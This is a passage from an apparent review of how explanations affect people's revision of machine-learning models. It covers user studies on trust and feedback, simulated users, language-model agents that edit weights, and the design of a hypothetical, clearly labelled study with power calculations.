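Participants were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers and got 38% of those right, compared with 31% of the rest. Confidence best predicted correctness with the videos, which were also the most effective explanations. With the other three explanations, confident answers were about as likely to be wrong as less confident ones. The saliency maps were misleading, because the most common answer for every goal was wrong.

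Towers and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and most of the overall ratings. People thought they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, although they were correct about half as often with the sentence. They gave the chart of expected rewards the lowest ratings, although it produced the second-highest accuracy. Much of that accuracy came from one goal, because only the agent that tried to lose a life had negative rewards and participants could recognise it from the minus sign.

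The design probably made the link between ratings and accuracy look weaker than it is. With four questions per explanation, the score of someone with a true success rate of 35% would have a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points from chance alone. No rating could correlate strongly with such a noisy score. Towers and colleagues say they would ask more questions next time and add attention checks, and some participants reported being confused by the task. But chance cannot explain why participants were so confident overall.

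The two experiments show that people can be wrong about how much an explanation has taught them. This matters for revision because a developer who misreads an explanation may correct the wrong thing. However, neither experiment recruited practitioners or involved revising a model.

Ratings and performance do sometimes agree. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), people who saw explanations were more satisfied and also much better at diagnosing an agent's problem. In one scenario, 86% found the cause with explanations, compared with 33% without. This agreement may depend on whether the explanation is correct. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict a simulated classifier's decisions from highlighted sections of a chart, and varied how well the highlights matched what the classifier used. People's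 ratings correlated with their success only when the highlights were completely correct. Outside an experiment, users rarely know whether an explanation is correct, so they can't tell when to trust their own sense of understanding.

### Correcting a face detector

Giving feedback can itself change people's opinion of a model. In a 2020 experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues, 153 online crowd workers reviewed 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn a box around every human face. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves and put mistakes in 18 of the photographs. All participants judged whether each result was correct. In half of the conditions, they also had to fix the boxes, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds, although the corrections did not change the system.

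The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. Participants who corrected the boxes thought the system was less accurate ($F(1,147)=6.99$, $p<0.01$) and trusted it less ($F(1,147)=7.61$, $p<0.01$). This happened whether the system was improving or getting worse. The effects were small, explaining roughly 4% and 5% of the variation.

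Participants were much better at judging the direction of change. Those who saw accuracy rise rated the change 1.4 standard deviations more positively than those who saw it stay the same, and correcting boxes had no significant effect on this. But participants' trust at the end did not depend significantly on whether accuracy had risen or fallen, so measuring trust alone would not have shown that they had noticed a change of 20 percentage points.

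Participants were worse at explaining the change. Those who saw accuracy rise agreed more strongly that the system was using their corrections properly than those who saw accuracy stay constant. Developers who see a model improve after they correct it could make the same mistake by crediting their corrections for a gain that ordinary further training would have produced.

In the 2020 experiment, the people who fixed boxes were also the ones who expected the system to learn. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated these two factors, using 107 participants and a constant accuracy of 80%. Believing that the system was learning had no significant effect on any measure. People who fixed boxes thought the system had changed for the worse, compared with people who only judged the results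 ($p<0.05$).

The researchers state in their abstract that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but this experiment provides little support for that. The effect on trust was not significant. They also classed the effect on perceived accuracy as not significant, with a reported $p$ of 0.050, although the $F$ value of 3.71 implies about 0.057. The experiment is also not an independent replication, because two of its four groups consist of participants from the 2020 experiment.

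Two further experiments, one with 144 crowd workers and one with 94 computer science students, used a text classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that had mattered most. Correcting the list of words did not significantly affect perceived accuracy or trust. Participants in every group thought the classifier became more accurate over the three rounds, although its accuracy never changed. Participants in every group had thought the face detector with constant accuracy became less accurate.

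Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from subjectivity, since people can reasonably disagree about which words are most important but not about whether a face is present. They acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity directly. Only the text classifier came with explanations, which could equally be the reason. Either way, people can see improvement in a model that hasn't changed, so a participant's report that a revised model seems better means little unless other participants have rated an unrevised one under the same conditions.

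### Explanations with and without a way to respond

In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 180 crowd workers, to test explanations and feedback together. Participants reviewed 20 emails that a model had labeled as hockey or baseball. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one type of explanation (the three most influential words in each email, or none) and one type of feedback (correcting or confirming the label, naming three words that the model should use, or none). Participants who gave feedback knew that the model would not learn from it until they had finished.

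The model in the first experiment was weak, with a test accuracy of 76.5%. Explanations made people more frustrated with it, less trusting and less willing to use it. Being able to give feedback had the opposite effects, so people who saw explanations but could not give feedback were the least satisfied. Their comments suggest that the explanations mainly showed them how poor the model was. If so, lower trust was a sensible response, and a researcher who treated high trust as the aim would have misjudged the explanations.

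Afterwards, the researchers applied each participant's feedback to the model, which allows a rare comparison between opinions and a real revision:

| Feedback | Trust, compared with no feedback | Perceived accuracy, compared with no feedback | Actual accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5% (unrevised) |
| Labels | Higher | No significant difference | 83.6% |
| Important words | Higher | Lower | 86.2% |

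The participants who improved the model most had the lowest opinion of its accuracy. They never saw the revised model, so they were not misjudging the revision. Everyone rated the same unrevised model on the same 20 emails, so their opinions differed because of what they were doing while they looked at it. Trust and perceived accuracy also moved in opposite directions, which is a good reason not to use one as a measure of the other.

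Explanations affected participants' opinions but had little effect on the revised models, which differed by less than 0.2 percentage points between participants who had seen explanations and those who had not. In this task, people already knew which words suggest hockey, so they could propose better words without seeing the model's.

The second experiment used a model with 94.4% accuracy. Average trust was 5.1 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the weak model, so trust ratings reflected the large difference in quality. Neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected frustration this time. Asking participants for important words without showing them an explanation reduced trust, compared with offering neither feedback nor explanations. The model had little room for improvement, and feedback raised its accuracy by 1.4 points when participants named words and by 0.7 when they gave labels.

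### Why feedback changes people's opinions

Honeycutt and colleagues think that correcting errors makes them more memorable. Their participants could move on quickly when the face detector was right but had to delete or draw boxes when it was wrong. Someone who spends most of their effort on the 18 photographs the detector got wrong may forget how easily they got through the other 72. This only partly explains the lower perceived accuracy among people who named words for the email sorter. They had to name words for every email, including those the model had sorted correctly, so close inspection alone may make a model look worse.

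People also expect models to improve. Smith-Renner and colleagues showed participants an email the weak model had mislabeled and asked how the model would label it now. Of those who had given feedback, 82% expected the right answer, as did 53% of those who had given none. Many participants wrote that such systems learn from their mistakes by themselves. This expectation may explain why feedback raised trust in the email sorter but lowered it in the face detector. Participants were asked whether they *would* trust the email sorter with their boss's emails, so they could take future improvement into account. The statements about the face detector described its current performance.

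People can judge a system's output more favourably when they feel in control, even if the output stays the same. In their 2026 review of earlier work, Honeycutt and colleagues report that users who could adjust the weights of a citation recommender found the same recommendations more relevant than other users did. But people become more frustrated when their feedback seems to have no effect than when they are never asked for any.

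The blackjack experiment by Furby and colleagues is less clear evidence for an effect of control. Some players could correct what the model had recognised, such as the total of their cards, and then see its new advice. Players who did this agreed with the model on 86.7% of moves, compared with 77.1% for the others, but they did not play significantly better. However, only 23 of the 52 people who could make corrections did so, and they may already have been more interested in the model. The researchers also counted a move as agreement if it matched the model's advice either before or after a correction, which gave players who made corrections more chances to agree. In a smaller study with 12 dermatology specialists, those who made corrections agreed with the model slightly less often.

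### What ratings can show

The best argument for collecting opinions is that a model's accuracy matters only if people are willing to use it. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a case in which train operators switched off automatic alarms they did not trust, and accidents increased. They also cite findings that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. If a revision makes a model more accurate but users like it less, they may go back to a worse method, and evaluating the model on a test set would not reveal this risk.

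There is less evidence that questionnaires predict adoption. Participants in the email experiments rated whether they would use the model to sort their boss's inbox, but the inbox was hypothetical and nobody checked what they did later. Stated willingness is probably a reasonable guide to first use, but it is a weaker guide to whether people will, or should, keep using a model after seeing its mistakes.

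Ratings also capture requirements that accuracy leaves out. In EXMOS, the dashboard with the best results also created the highest workload, which would matter to a clinic deciding whether to buy it. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) studied explanations that describe what would have to change for a model to give a different answer. People's satisfaction depended largely on whether the change was feasible and whether they found the explanation trustworthy and complete. For example, an explanation that a loan applicant would need to double their income might describe the model accurately but be useless to the applicant.

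Experts may be better judges than the crowd workers and students who supplied most of these ratings. Shymanski and colleagues cite earlier evidence that subjective measures are more informative when they come from people who know the task. An engineer who has revised many models has seen which promising corrections failed, but none of these experiments compared engineers' opinions of a revised model with its performance on new data.

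## Simulated users and language models in place of participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and each one produces few revised models. EXMOS needed 92 participants to compare three dashboards on a single model. Researchers who want more trials, or trials that others can repeat exactly, often replace the participants with software. The simplest substitute is a dataset that already contains the right corrections. More recently, researchers have used language models to play the participant's role or to repair models directly.

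### Ready-made masks in place of a dermatologist

Teso and Kersting tested CAIPI with a simulated user that always gave the right label and marked every irrelevant part of the input that the explanation had highlighted. They noted that real corrections may be incomplete or noisy, especially from non-experts, and suggested giving such corrections less weight in training. The only people in their study were 17 undergraduates, who watched prepared learning sessions and never corrected a model. When the explanations came to show the right rule, 65% believed the system had learned it, versus 35% when there were no explanations and 12% when the explanations stayed wrong.

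Kadir, Nunnari and Sonntag (2023), in *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists’ feedback*, used simulated feedback because real feedback is costly and slow to collect, especially in medicine. Despite the title, no dermatologist took part. The experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers took a network that could already distinguish moles, melanomas (a dangerous skin cancer) and benign keratoses.
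2. They took 2,560 images from a public collection with masks for five visual features of skin lesions, such as streaks and globules. They merged the masks for each image and treated the result as the area a dermatologist would have marked.
3. For each training image, software computed a Grad-CAM map and turned it into a black-and-white one.
4. The software measured the IoU of this map and the merged mask. It then fine-tuned the network with a loss that gave the label a weight of 70% and the overlap 30%.
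5. The researchers tested the network on a tenth of the images, which they had kept out of training.

They also fine-tuned the network with labels alone and with masks alone:

| | IoU | Accuracy | Moles recognised | Melanomas recognised | Keratoses recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.106 | 74% | 75% | 74% | 61% |
| Labels and masks | 0.127 | 64% | 59% | 78% | 72% |
| Masks only | 0.18 | 76% | 85% | 49% | 64% |

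Kadir and colleagues conclude that using both kinds of feedback improved the explanations while preserving accuracy. The average recognition rate for the three classes did stay at 70% when masks were added, but overall accuracy fell by ten points. The figures fit a test set of about 195 moles, 44 melanomas and 17 keratoses. If so, the network with masks recognised about two more melanomas and two more keratoses, but mislabelled about 31 more moles. A clinic might accept more false alarms to catch more cancers, but a gain of two melanomas could easily be due to chance. Training on masks alone gave the best overlap and the highest accuracy, but missed half the melanomas.

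### What perfect corrections leave out

Researchers can use a simulated user to test the update method separately from the person. If the model improves when every correction is right, the method can work given good feedback; otherwise, more accurate corrections from people would not have helped.

Teso and Kersting tested corrections on small coloured grids in which two different rules always gave the same label, so labels alone could not show which rule to learn. Corrections pointing to one of the rules had little effect on a simple classifier that spread its weights over many features, but they clearly steered a similar classifier that favoured a few features.

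The simulation leaves out most of what made revision hard for people. At 30 seconds per image, a dermatologist would need 17 hours to outline the roughly 2,050 different training images in the skin-lesion study, and would probably get tired and make mistakes. Real users also miss faults, and so can't correct them. The data scientists who examined the census model noticed only a quarter of the altered features.

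A simulated user's knowledge may also differ from a person's. Teso and Kersting used a statistical procedure to choose about a fifth of the words as relevant in a test on messages about Christianity and atheism. Such a procedure could select the name of a frequent author because it predicts the label, but a person would reject it.

Most of the correction methods that Delzer and Bender (2026) tested in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* require information about which training images contain the misleading cue. They tried each of these methods with the correct information and with estimates from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps to find a model's different strategies. SpRAy worked less well when features were complex or when very few images broke the link between cue and label. Explanation-based methods still generally did better than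 the others, but the results with correct information show what is possible, and a developer should expect less.

### Removing concepts: six students and a language model

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (September 2025), people and a language model gave the same kind of feedback. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on concepts that people can understand, then predicts the label from those scores. One of the two models tested used recurring image patches as concepts, and the other used phrases such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak".

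The user marks concepts that should not matter, and the software removes them. Other concepts may still carry the same information, so a method called CBDebug then retrains the model. It gives each training image a weight that breaks the link between the removed concepts and the label:

$$u=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

Here $\eta$ is the estimated probability that the image's combination of concept scores and label came from a copy of the data with shuffled labels.

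Suppose that 45 of 50 waterbirds appear on water, but only 5 of 50 landbirds do. After shuffling, about 25 images would show a waterbird on water. For this combination, $\eta=25/(25+45)\approx0.36$, so each of the 45 original images gets a weight of 0.56. Each of the five waterbirds on land gets a weight of 5. All four combinations of bird and background then have the same total weight, and the background no longer predicts the label. CBDebug also adds pieces of the unwanted concepts, such as bamboo, to images with low weights while keeping their labels.

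Six computer science graduate students each reviewed both types of model on two datasets. In Waterbirds, the background is misleading. In MetaShift, which shows cats and dogs, the misleading cue is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. The instructions explained spurious correlations and asked the students to find them. For the model with phrases, the researchers also collected feedback from GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model. They measured accuracy on the group where each model did worst, such as waterbirds on land:

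| Concepts and dataset | Feedback from | Original | After removal | Removal and ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, Waterbirds | Students | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Patches, MetaShift | Students | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Phrases, Waterbirds | Students | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Phrases, Waterbirds | GPT-3.5-turbo | 25.8% | 2.5% | 38.0% | 58.3% |
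| Phrases, MetaShift | Students | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |
| Phrases, MetaShift | GPT-3.5-turbo | 84.5% | 79.6% | 83.0% | 87.5% |

Average accuracy over all images was also higher with CBDebug. For phrases on Waterbirds, it rose from 63.5% to 73.6% with the students' feedback and to 76.0% with the language model's. The other gains were at most 1.4 points.

Removing concepts without retraining made the phrase models much worse, because they used only about 10 to 30 concepts and relied heavily on the unwanted ones. Even when the students correctly identified which concepts to remove, removing them could therefore reduce accuracy until someone retrained the model.

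The language model's feedback worked about as well as the students'. Its lead on Waterbirds is well within the variation between student sessions (a standard deviation of 16 points). However, its prompt defined a spurious concept as one that is not a physical attribute of the object and may correlate with the label because of bias in the data. That definition makes it easy to reject "beach" and keep "hooked seabird beak". The result shows that a language model can sort a list of named concepts, but not that it can discover a fault nobody has described.

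It is also unclear how much the choice of concepts mattered. Pairs of students who reviewed the same phrase model agreed on only 51% of their choices for Waterbirds and 45% for MetaShift, and the language model removed more concepts than the students did. CBDebug still improved the average result. The researchers did not try removing concepts at random, which would have shown how good the feedback needs to be.

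Automation let the researchers test on two more datasets without recruiting participants. On photographs of faces labelled by hair colour, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On skin lesions, AUC rose from 39% to 58%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Fourteen language models repeat the EXMOS task

Before language models, researchers tried simpler stand-ins for participants. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes training an algorithm on each type of explanation and checking whether the algorithm did well with the explanations that helped people. Its new user studies had 20 participants for each explanation setting, who answered questions about models but did not revise them.

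*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) repeated the task from EXMOS with 14 multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. Each model received the information from one of the three dashboards and proposed which features to keep and which patients to exclude. Software retrained the diabetes classifier, measured its accuracy on 116 patients and reported the result before the next attempt. Each run had five attempts, and the best one counted.

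Each language model had 100 runs per dashboard, except one that had 40 because it needed so much computation. The runs produced about 20,000 proposed revisions, far more than 70 healthcare workers could produce in 15 minutes each.

Kenny and colleagues then ranked the dashboards by average improvement and compared the ranking with the human one, using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

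where $d$ is the difference between a dashboard's two ranks and $n$ is the number of dashboards. With three dashboards and no ties, this becomes $1-\sum d^2/4$, and there are only six possible rankings:

| Ranking, best first | $\sum d^2$ | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| Combined, data-centred, model-centred (the human ranking) | 0 | 1 |
| Combined, model-centred, data-centred | 2 | 0.5 |
| Data-centred, combined, model-centred | 2 | 0.5 |
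| Data-centred, model-centred, combined | 6 | −0.5 |
| Model-centred, combined, data-centred | 6 | −0.5 |
| Model-centred, data-centred, combined | 8 | −1 |

The correlation with the human ranking can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and half of all random rankings give a positive value. Six language models scored 1, six scored 0.5 and two scored −0.5, so 12 of the 14 correlations were positive. If each model had ranked the dashboards at random and independently, 12 or more positive results would occur only 0.6% of the time. However, the models all worked on the same patient records with similar prompts, and several came from the same company, so the evidence is weaker than that probability suggests. Only five models had 95% intervals entirely above zero.

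The table also shows that the correlation is positive exactly when the combined dashboard beats the model-centred one. This was the only clear difference in the human experiment, because the data-centred and model-centred groups did not differ significantly and the combined dashboard's lead over the data-centred one was doubtful. The 12 language models therefore reproduced the one clear human result. Whether they matched the rest of the ranking matters much less.

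Even this agreement could partly come from a difference in set-up. All three EXMOS groups could see a picture of the feature distributions, but the model-centred condition has none in the code that Kenny and colleagues released for the open-weight models. This may have disadvantaged the language models in that condition compared with the human group.

The improvements are also uncertain. As in EXMOS, the same patients were used to choose the best revision and to score it. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge this and examined 420 fourth attempts. Forty beat every earlier attempt in their run, but 19 of those did so by a single patient. Another language model reviewed the reasoning and found that 88 of the 420 responses contradicted the figures or rules supplied. These responses set a new best about as often as the rest (9.1% against 9.6%), so misreading the explanation seemed to make little difference.

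Running a language model more times makes its ranking more certain, but no closer to people's. Suppose people improve accuracy by 4 points with one dashboard and 3 with another. If a language model falls short of them by 2 points with the first and 0.5 with the second, it improves accuracy by 2 and 2.5 points and ranks the dashboards the wrong way round, however often it repeats the task. Kenny and colleagues point out that the model's ranking will match people's if its two errors differ by less than the two human averages do.

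Their results from four types of study fit this argument. Across 26 comparisons, language models agreed with people more often when the difference measured in people was larger (rank correlation 0.54). Language models are therefore most reliable for large differences, which a small study with people could also detect.

A model that did well on one task could do poorly on another. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human ranking perfectly in studies of teaching and of reliance on advice about incomes, but were the only two models with negative correlations on the EXMOS task. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to complement user studies rather than replace them.

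### AI agents that repair models

Language models can also act as the engineer. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 image models with planted faults of the kind that occur when someone moves a model between systems, such as colour channels in the wrong order or filters that are back to front. The agent could inspect the weights and run the model up to 50 times, but it could not retrain it. After the first round, it did not know whether there was a fault.

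The agent used measurements of the model's internals instead of heatmaps. During training, many image networks store the average and variance of each layer's activations. The agent compared these with the values on new images and looked for the first layer where they diverged. Li and colleagues counted a model as repaired if the edit restored at least 80% of the lost score.

| Agent's diagnosis | Faulty models | Repaired |
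|---|---|---|
| Correct | 124 | 115 |
| Partly correct | 25 | 8 |
| Wrong | 13 | 0 |

The agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and left all 21 fault-free ones unchanged. It nearly always repaired a fault that it had diagnosed correctly, whereas the human studies of planted faults did not measure how often a diagnosis led to a repair. However, most of the agent's faults could be reversed exactly, which is not possible for an engineer who discovers that a classifier relies on agar.

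Li and colleagues also tested whether a script could do the agent's job. They wrote the script after seeing the faults and the agent's solutions, and it repaired 30 of 48 models, compared with the agent's 33. On five new types of fault, the agent repaired all 15 models and the unchanged script repaired four. The agent's main advantage was that nobody had to tell it what kinds of fault to look for.

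Li and colleagues tested whether activation statistics help the agent diagnose faults in vision transformers, a newer type of image network that doesn't store them. They gave the agent the same 12 faulty transformers with and without statistics from the fault-free model. It repaired eight with the statistics and four without, and missed no faults with them, compared with four without. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the agent and the faults were the same in both conditions.

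Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, studied errors closer to those that practitioners try to fix, such as a classifier that confuses two classes or mislabels sketches. Without seeing the images, five language models inspected activations and each feature's contribution to the output, then edited the weights. The researchers told the models what to correct and gave them a few labelled examples, so the models did not have to find the fault themselves.

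Some networks were much easier to edit than others. Ropinski and Kranz trained networks to cope with the kind of edits that language models usually make, and compared them with ordinary ones. They scored each edit on new images, taking into account both its success and its side effects:

| Task | Editor | Ordinary network | Network prepared for editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a confusion between classes | GPT-6 Astra | 0.46 | 0.79 |
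| Fixing a confusion between classes | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Moving a bird species to another class | GPT-6 Astra | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Moving a bird species to another class | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

These are among the settings where preparation helped most. In four of the nine settings, ordinary networks were already easy to edit and preparation added little. The editors had the same inspection tools for both kinds of network, so the comparison measures the effect of training the network differently, but not how much the information about activations and features helped.

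In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose a benchmark in which a language model would repair faulty reinforcement-learning agents with and without various explanation methods. They have not yet published results, but they cite an earlier benchmark, ALMANACS, in which a language model made predictions from explanations and no explanation method did better than giving no explanation.

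Rachum and colleagues accept that an explanation that helps a language model may not help a person, but they think a method that fails to help a language model is unlikely to help a human practitioner. The second claim seems doubtful for visual explanations. A language model can read thousands of lines of code and run its own tests, so it may gain nothing from a heatmap that would immediately show a person where to look.

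## How to design a study that isolates the effect of explanations

Suppose a research team wants to know whether heatmaps help engineers repair an image classifier. Kenny and colleagues offer a precise version of the question. For an explanation $\xi$, they define

$$M(\xi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(AI^+)\right]$$

where $AI^+$ is the model after someone has revised it using that explanation, $\phi$ is a score such as accuracy, and the average runs over both people and models. They recommend comparing explanations with each other and with a control that has none. The effect of heatmaps is then $M(\text{heatmaps})-M(\text{none})$.

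The study worked out here would estimate that difference. Nobody has run it, and its figures are invented to show how each choice matters.

### A fault that people can find without heatmaps

The classifier distinguishes photographs of bicycles from those of motorcycles. The researchers add an orange date stamp, like those old cameras printed, to 90% of the motorcycle photographs and 10% of the bicycle photographs in the training data. A photograph is "matching" if it follows this pattern (a stamped motorcycle or an unstamped bicycle) and "conflicting" if it does not. The trained model correctly classifies 96% of matching photographs and 60% of conflicting ones.

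Each participant gets 500 new photographs that follow the same pattern, as new data from the same source usually would. If the pattern were reversed, ordinary further training could undo the fault, as probably happened in the DeepFuse study. The model misclassifies about 18 of the 450 matching photographs and 20 of the 50 conflicting ones, so a careful engineer could discover the stamp by looking at the mistakes. If only a heatmap could reveal the fault, the result would be known in advance.

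The researchers train 28 copies of the classifier from different random starting points and check that each one relies on the stamp. Every arm of the study receives all 28 copies, so no arm starts with better models.

### Four arms

| Arm | How the model changes | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Software continues training on the 500 photographs and their labels | Against the unrevised model: more data and training |
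| Automatic masks | Software also outlines each vehicle and penalises attention outside the outline | Against ordinary fine-tuning: the attention loss, with masks nobody has checked |
| Person without explanations | An engineer has 90 minutes to revise the model | Against automatic masks: the engineer's judgement, time and edits |
| Person with explanations | An engineer has the same 90 minutes and also sees heatmaps | Against the person without explanations: the heatmaps |

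Suppose the four arms average 79%, 83%, 84% and 87% accuracy. A researcher who ran only the first and last arms would credit the heatmaps with an eight-point gain, although they added only three points, the difference between the last two arms. EXMOS, by contrast, had no arm without explanations.

Both groups of engineers need the same tools for redrawing or accepting the automatic outlines, removing or altering photographs, and retraining the model. If only one group could draw masks, the comparison would mix the effects of heatmaps and masks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers trials of AI assistance, recommends giving the control group an identical interface with the AI feature switched off. Here, the control group would see the plain photograph wherever the other group sees a heatmap.

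Heatmaps might also help just by making people look at each photograph for longer. The team could test this with a placebo arm, in which engineers see heatmaps from an unrelated network. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two experiments on attitudes to policy that included an interactive placebo. However, a placebo arm would require another 28 engineers, so it makes more sense as a follow-up if heatmaps help.

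### Three test sets that stay hidden

The researchers set aside 1,000 further photographs and make two versions of each, one with a stamp and one without. This lets them calculate accuracy for any relationship between stamp and label. If a share $q$ of the test photographs is matching, then

$$\text{accuracy}=q\,a_{\text{match}}+(1-q)\,a_{\text{conflict}}$$

where $a_{\text{match}}$ and $a_{\text{conflict}}$ are the model's accuracies on the two kinds of photograph. The three test sets use values of $q$ of 90%, 50% and 10%:

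| Model | Matching | Conflicting | Like the training data | Stamp independent of label | Stamp reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrevised | 96% | 60% | 92.4% | 78% | 63.6% |
| Ignores the stamp | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Has learned the stamp in reverse | 60% | 96% | 63.6% | 78% | 92.4% |

The unrevised model scores highest on data like the training data, and the model that has learned the opposite shortcut scores highest on reversed data. The repaired model scores highest on the independent set, so that set should supply the main outcome. But the other two models score the same on it, so the team needs all three sets to see what a revision has done.

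Participants see accuracy only on their 500 working photographs. Software scores the test sets once, after the last session, so nobody can choose revisions based on their test scores.

An engineer who removes the stamp's influence will see the displayed accuracy fall from about 92% to 88% and may undo the repair. The researchers should therefore pay a bonus for accuracy on photographs from other cameras, and tell participants that the model will be used on those photographs. This instruction is a hint, so both groups should receive it.

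### Separating diagnosis, accuracy and reasonableness

Before making any changes, participants write down what they think is wrong with the model. Coders who don't know the participant's group record whether the answer identifies the stamp and how many nonexistent faults it lists. If engineers with heatmaps find the stamp more often but do not produce better models, the problem is in how they try to fix the model.

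Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues used a similar measure in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026). They weakened a model of bicycle rentals by training it on less data, then asked 42 people where it made large errors. The correct answers came from a fuller model. Participants chose correctly about 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. They answered without the assistant or written guidance that had earlier helped them interpret the explanations, so the score reflected what they had learned.

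Three raters from outside the team then judge whether each revised model's attention is reasonable, using Gao and colleagues' two questions. With four arms of 28 models each and 25 photographs per model, each rater sees 2,800 heatmaps, which takes just under eight hours at ten seconds per heatmap. Software draws all the heatmaps in the same style and shuffles them. The raters may still guess which models were trained on masks, because those models' heatmaps tend to be more compact.

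The team should report these ratings separately from accuracy. Engineers who see heatmaps can keep revising until the heatmaps look right, so their group has an advantage on this measure even if the model still uses the stamp. The team can check whether it does with the paired test photographs, by measuring how often adding the stamp changes the prediction.

### One participant, one score

A revised model makes thousands of predictions, but they all depend on one engineer's decisions. Treating those predictions as independent makes a small study look far more conclusive than it is.

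Suppose 12 people in each group revise a model, and each model classifies 500 test images. The groups average 80% and 83%, with a standard deviation of four points between participants. Someone who counts 6,000 independent predictions per group gets a standard error of 0.7 points for the difference, which is then 4.2 standard errors from zero ($p\approx0.00002$). With one score per participant, the standard error is

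$$4\sqrt{\frac{2}{12}}\approx1.63$$

and the difference is only 1.84 standard errors from zero ($p\approx0.08$). The second calculation is correct, because the researchers want to know what would happen with other engineers.

The automatic arms have no participants, but their results vary with the random choices made in training. Fine-tuning each of the 28 copies measures this variation and avoids relying on a single baseline run, which the DeepFuse study may have used.

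The team can also reduce the noise in the engineers' scores by applying each person's final edits five times with different random seeds and averaging the results. If the variance of 16 (a standard deviation of four) consists of 12 from differences between people and 4 from randomness in training, five runs reduce it to $12+4/5=12.8$. The extra runs require only computing time and reduce the number of engineers needed by a fifth.

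### How many engineers

The number of people needed per group depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, $\delta$, and the standard deviation between participants, $\sigma$:

$$n=\frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of a false positive and $1-\beta$ is the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$. With the usual values of 5% and 80%, the two $z$ terms are 1.96 and 0.84, so $n\approx15.7\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$. To detect a difference of three points when the standard deviation is four, the study needs

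$$n=\frac{15.7\times16}{9}\approx28$$

engineers in each group, or 56 in all. A *t*-test needs about one more per group because it has to estimate the standard deviation.

| Smallest difference worth detecting | SD of 3 points | SD of 4 points | SD of 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 36 per group | 63 | 142 |
| 3 points | 16 | 28 | 63 |
| 5 points | 6 | 11 | 23 |

With 12 people per group, the study would have 80% power only for differences of about 1.15 standard deviations, or 4.6 points. It would miss a real benefit of three points more than half the time.

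Samples of this size are nevertheless common. *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* (Caine, 2016) examined every paper from the 2014 meeting of CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction. The most common sample size was 12, and in-person experiments that assigned each person to one condition averaged 26 participants. An experiment that splits 26 people into two groups has 80% power only for differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more. Caine warns against choosing a sample size just because others have used it. *Small, Medium, Large?* (Ortloff, Martius and colleagues, 2025) cites a later count in which only five of 519 experimental papers at CHI had used a power analysis to choose the sample size.

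A stricter standard quickly becomes impractical for studies of engineers. The trial guidelines recommend an $\alpha$ of 0.005 for new claims and, without better information, planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. With that $\alpha$ and an effect of 0.4, the formula gives 167 people per group. Online studies can recruit that many people. *The As-If Machine* had a target of 300 per group, and Xuan and colleagues recruited 320 people for a study of explanations. But in the latter study, 71% of participants reported less than moderate familiarity with AI. For a study of engineers, 28 per group at the usual $\alpha$ of 0.05 is a reasonable compromise if the team treats a positive result as provisional and someone else repeats the study.

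The standard deviation of four points is the weakest part of the calculation. If a pilot with 12 engineers found this value, the true value could still plausibly be from about 2.8 to 6.8, so the study would need between 14 and 81 people per group. Language models can help test the instructions before a pilot, but they cannot show how much engineers differ.

### Getting more from fewer people

Before the main task, each participant could spend 20 minutes repairing a different classifier without heatmaps. If scores on this warm-up correlate at 0.5 with scores on the main task, adjusting for them removes a quarter of the variance and reduces the required sample from 28 to 21 participants per group. The researchers should collect these scores before assigning anyone to a group, and balance the groups by experience with computer vision.

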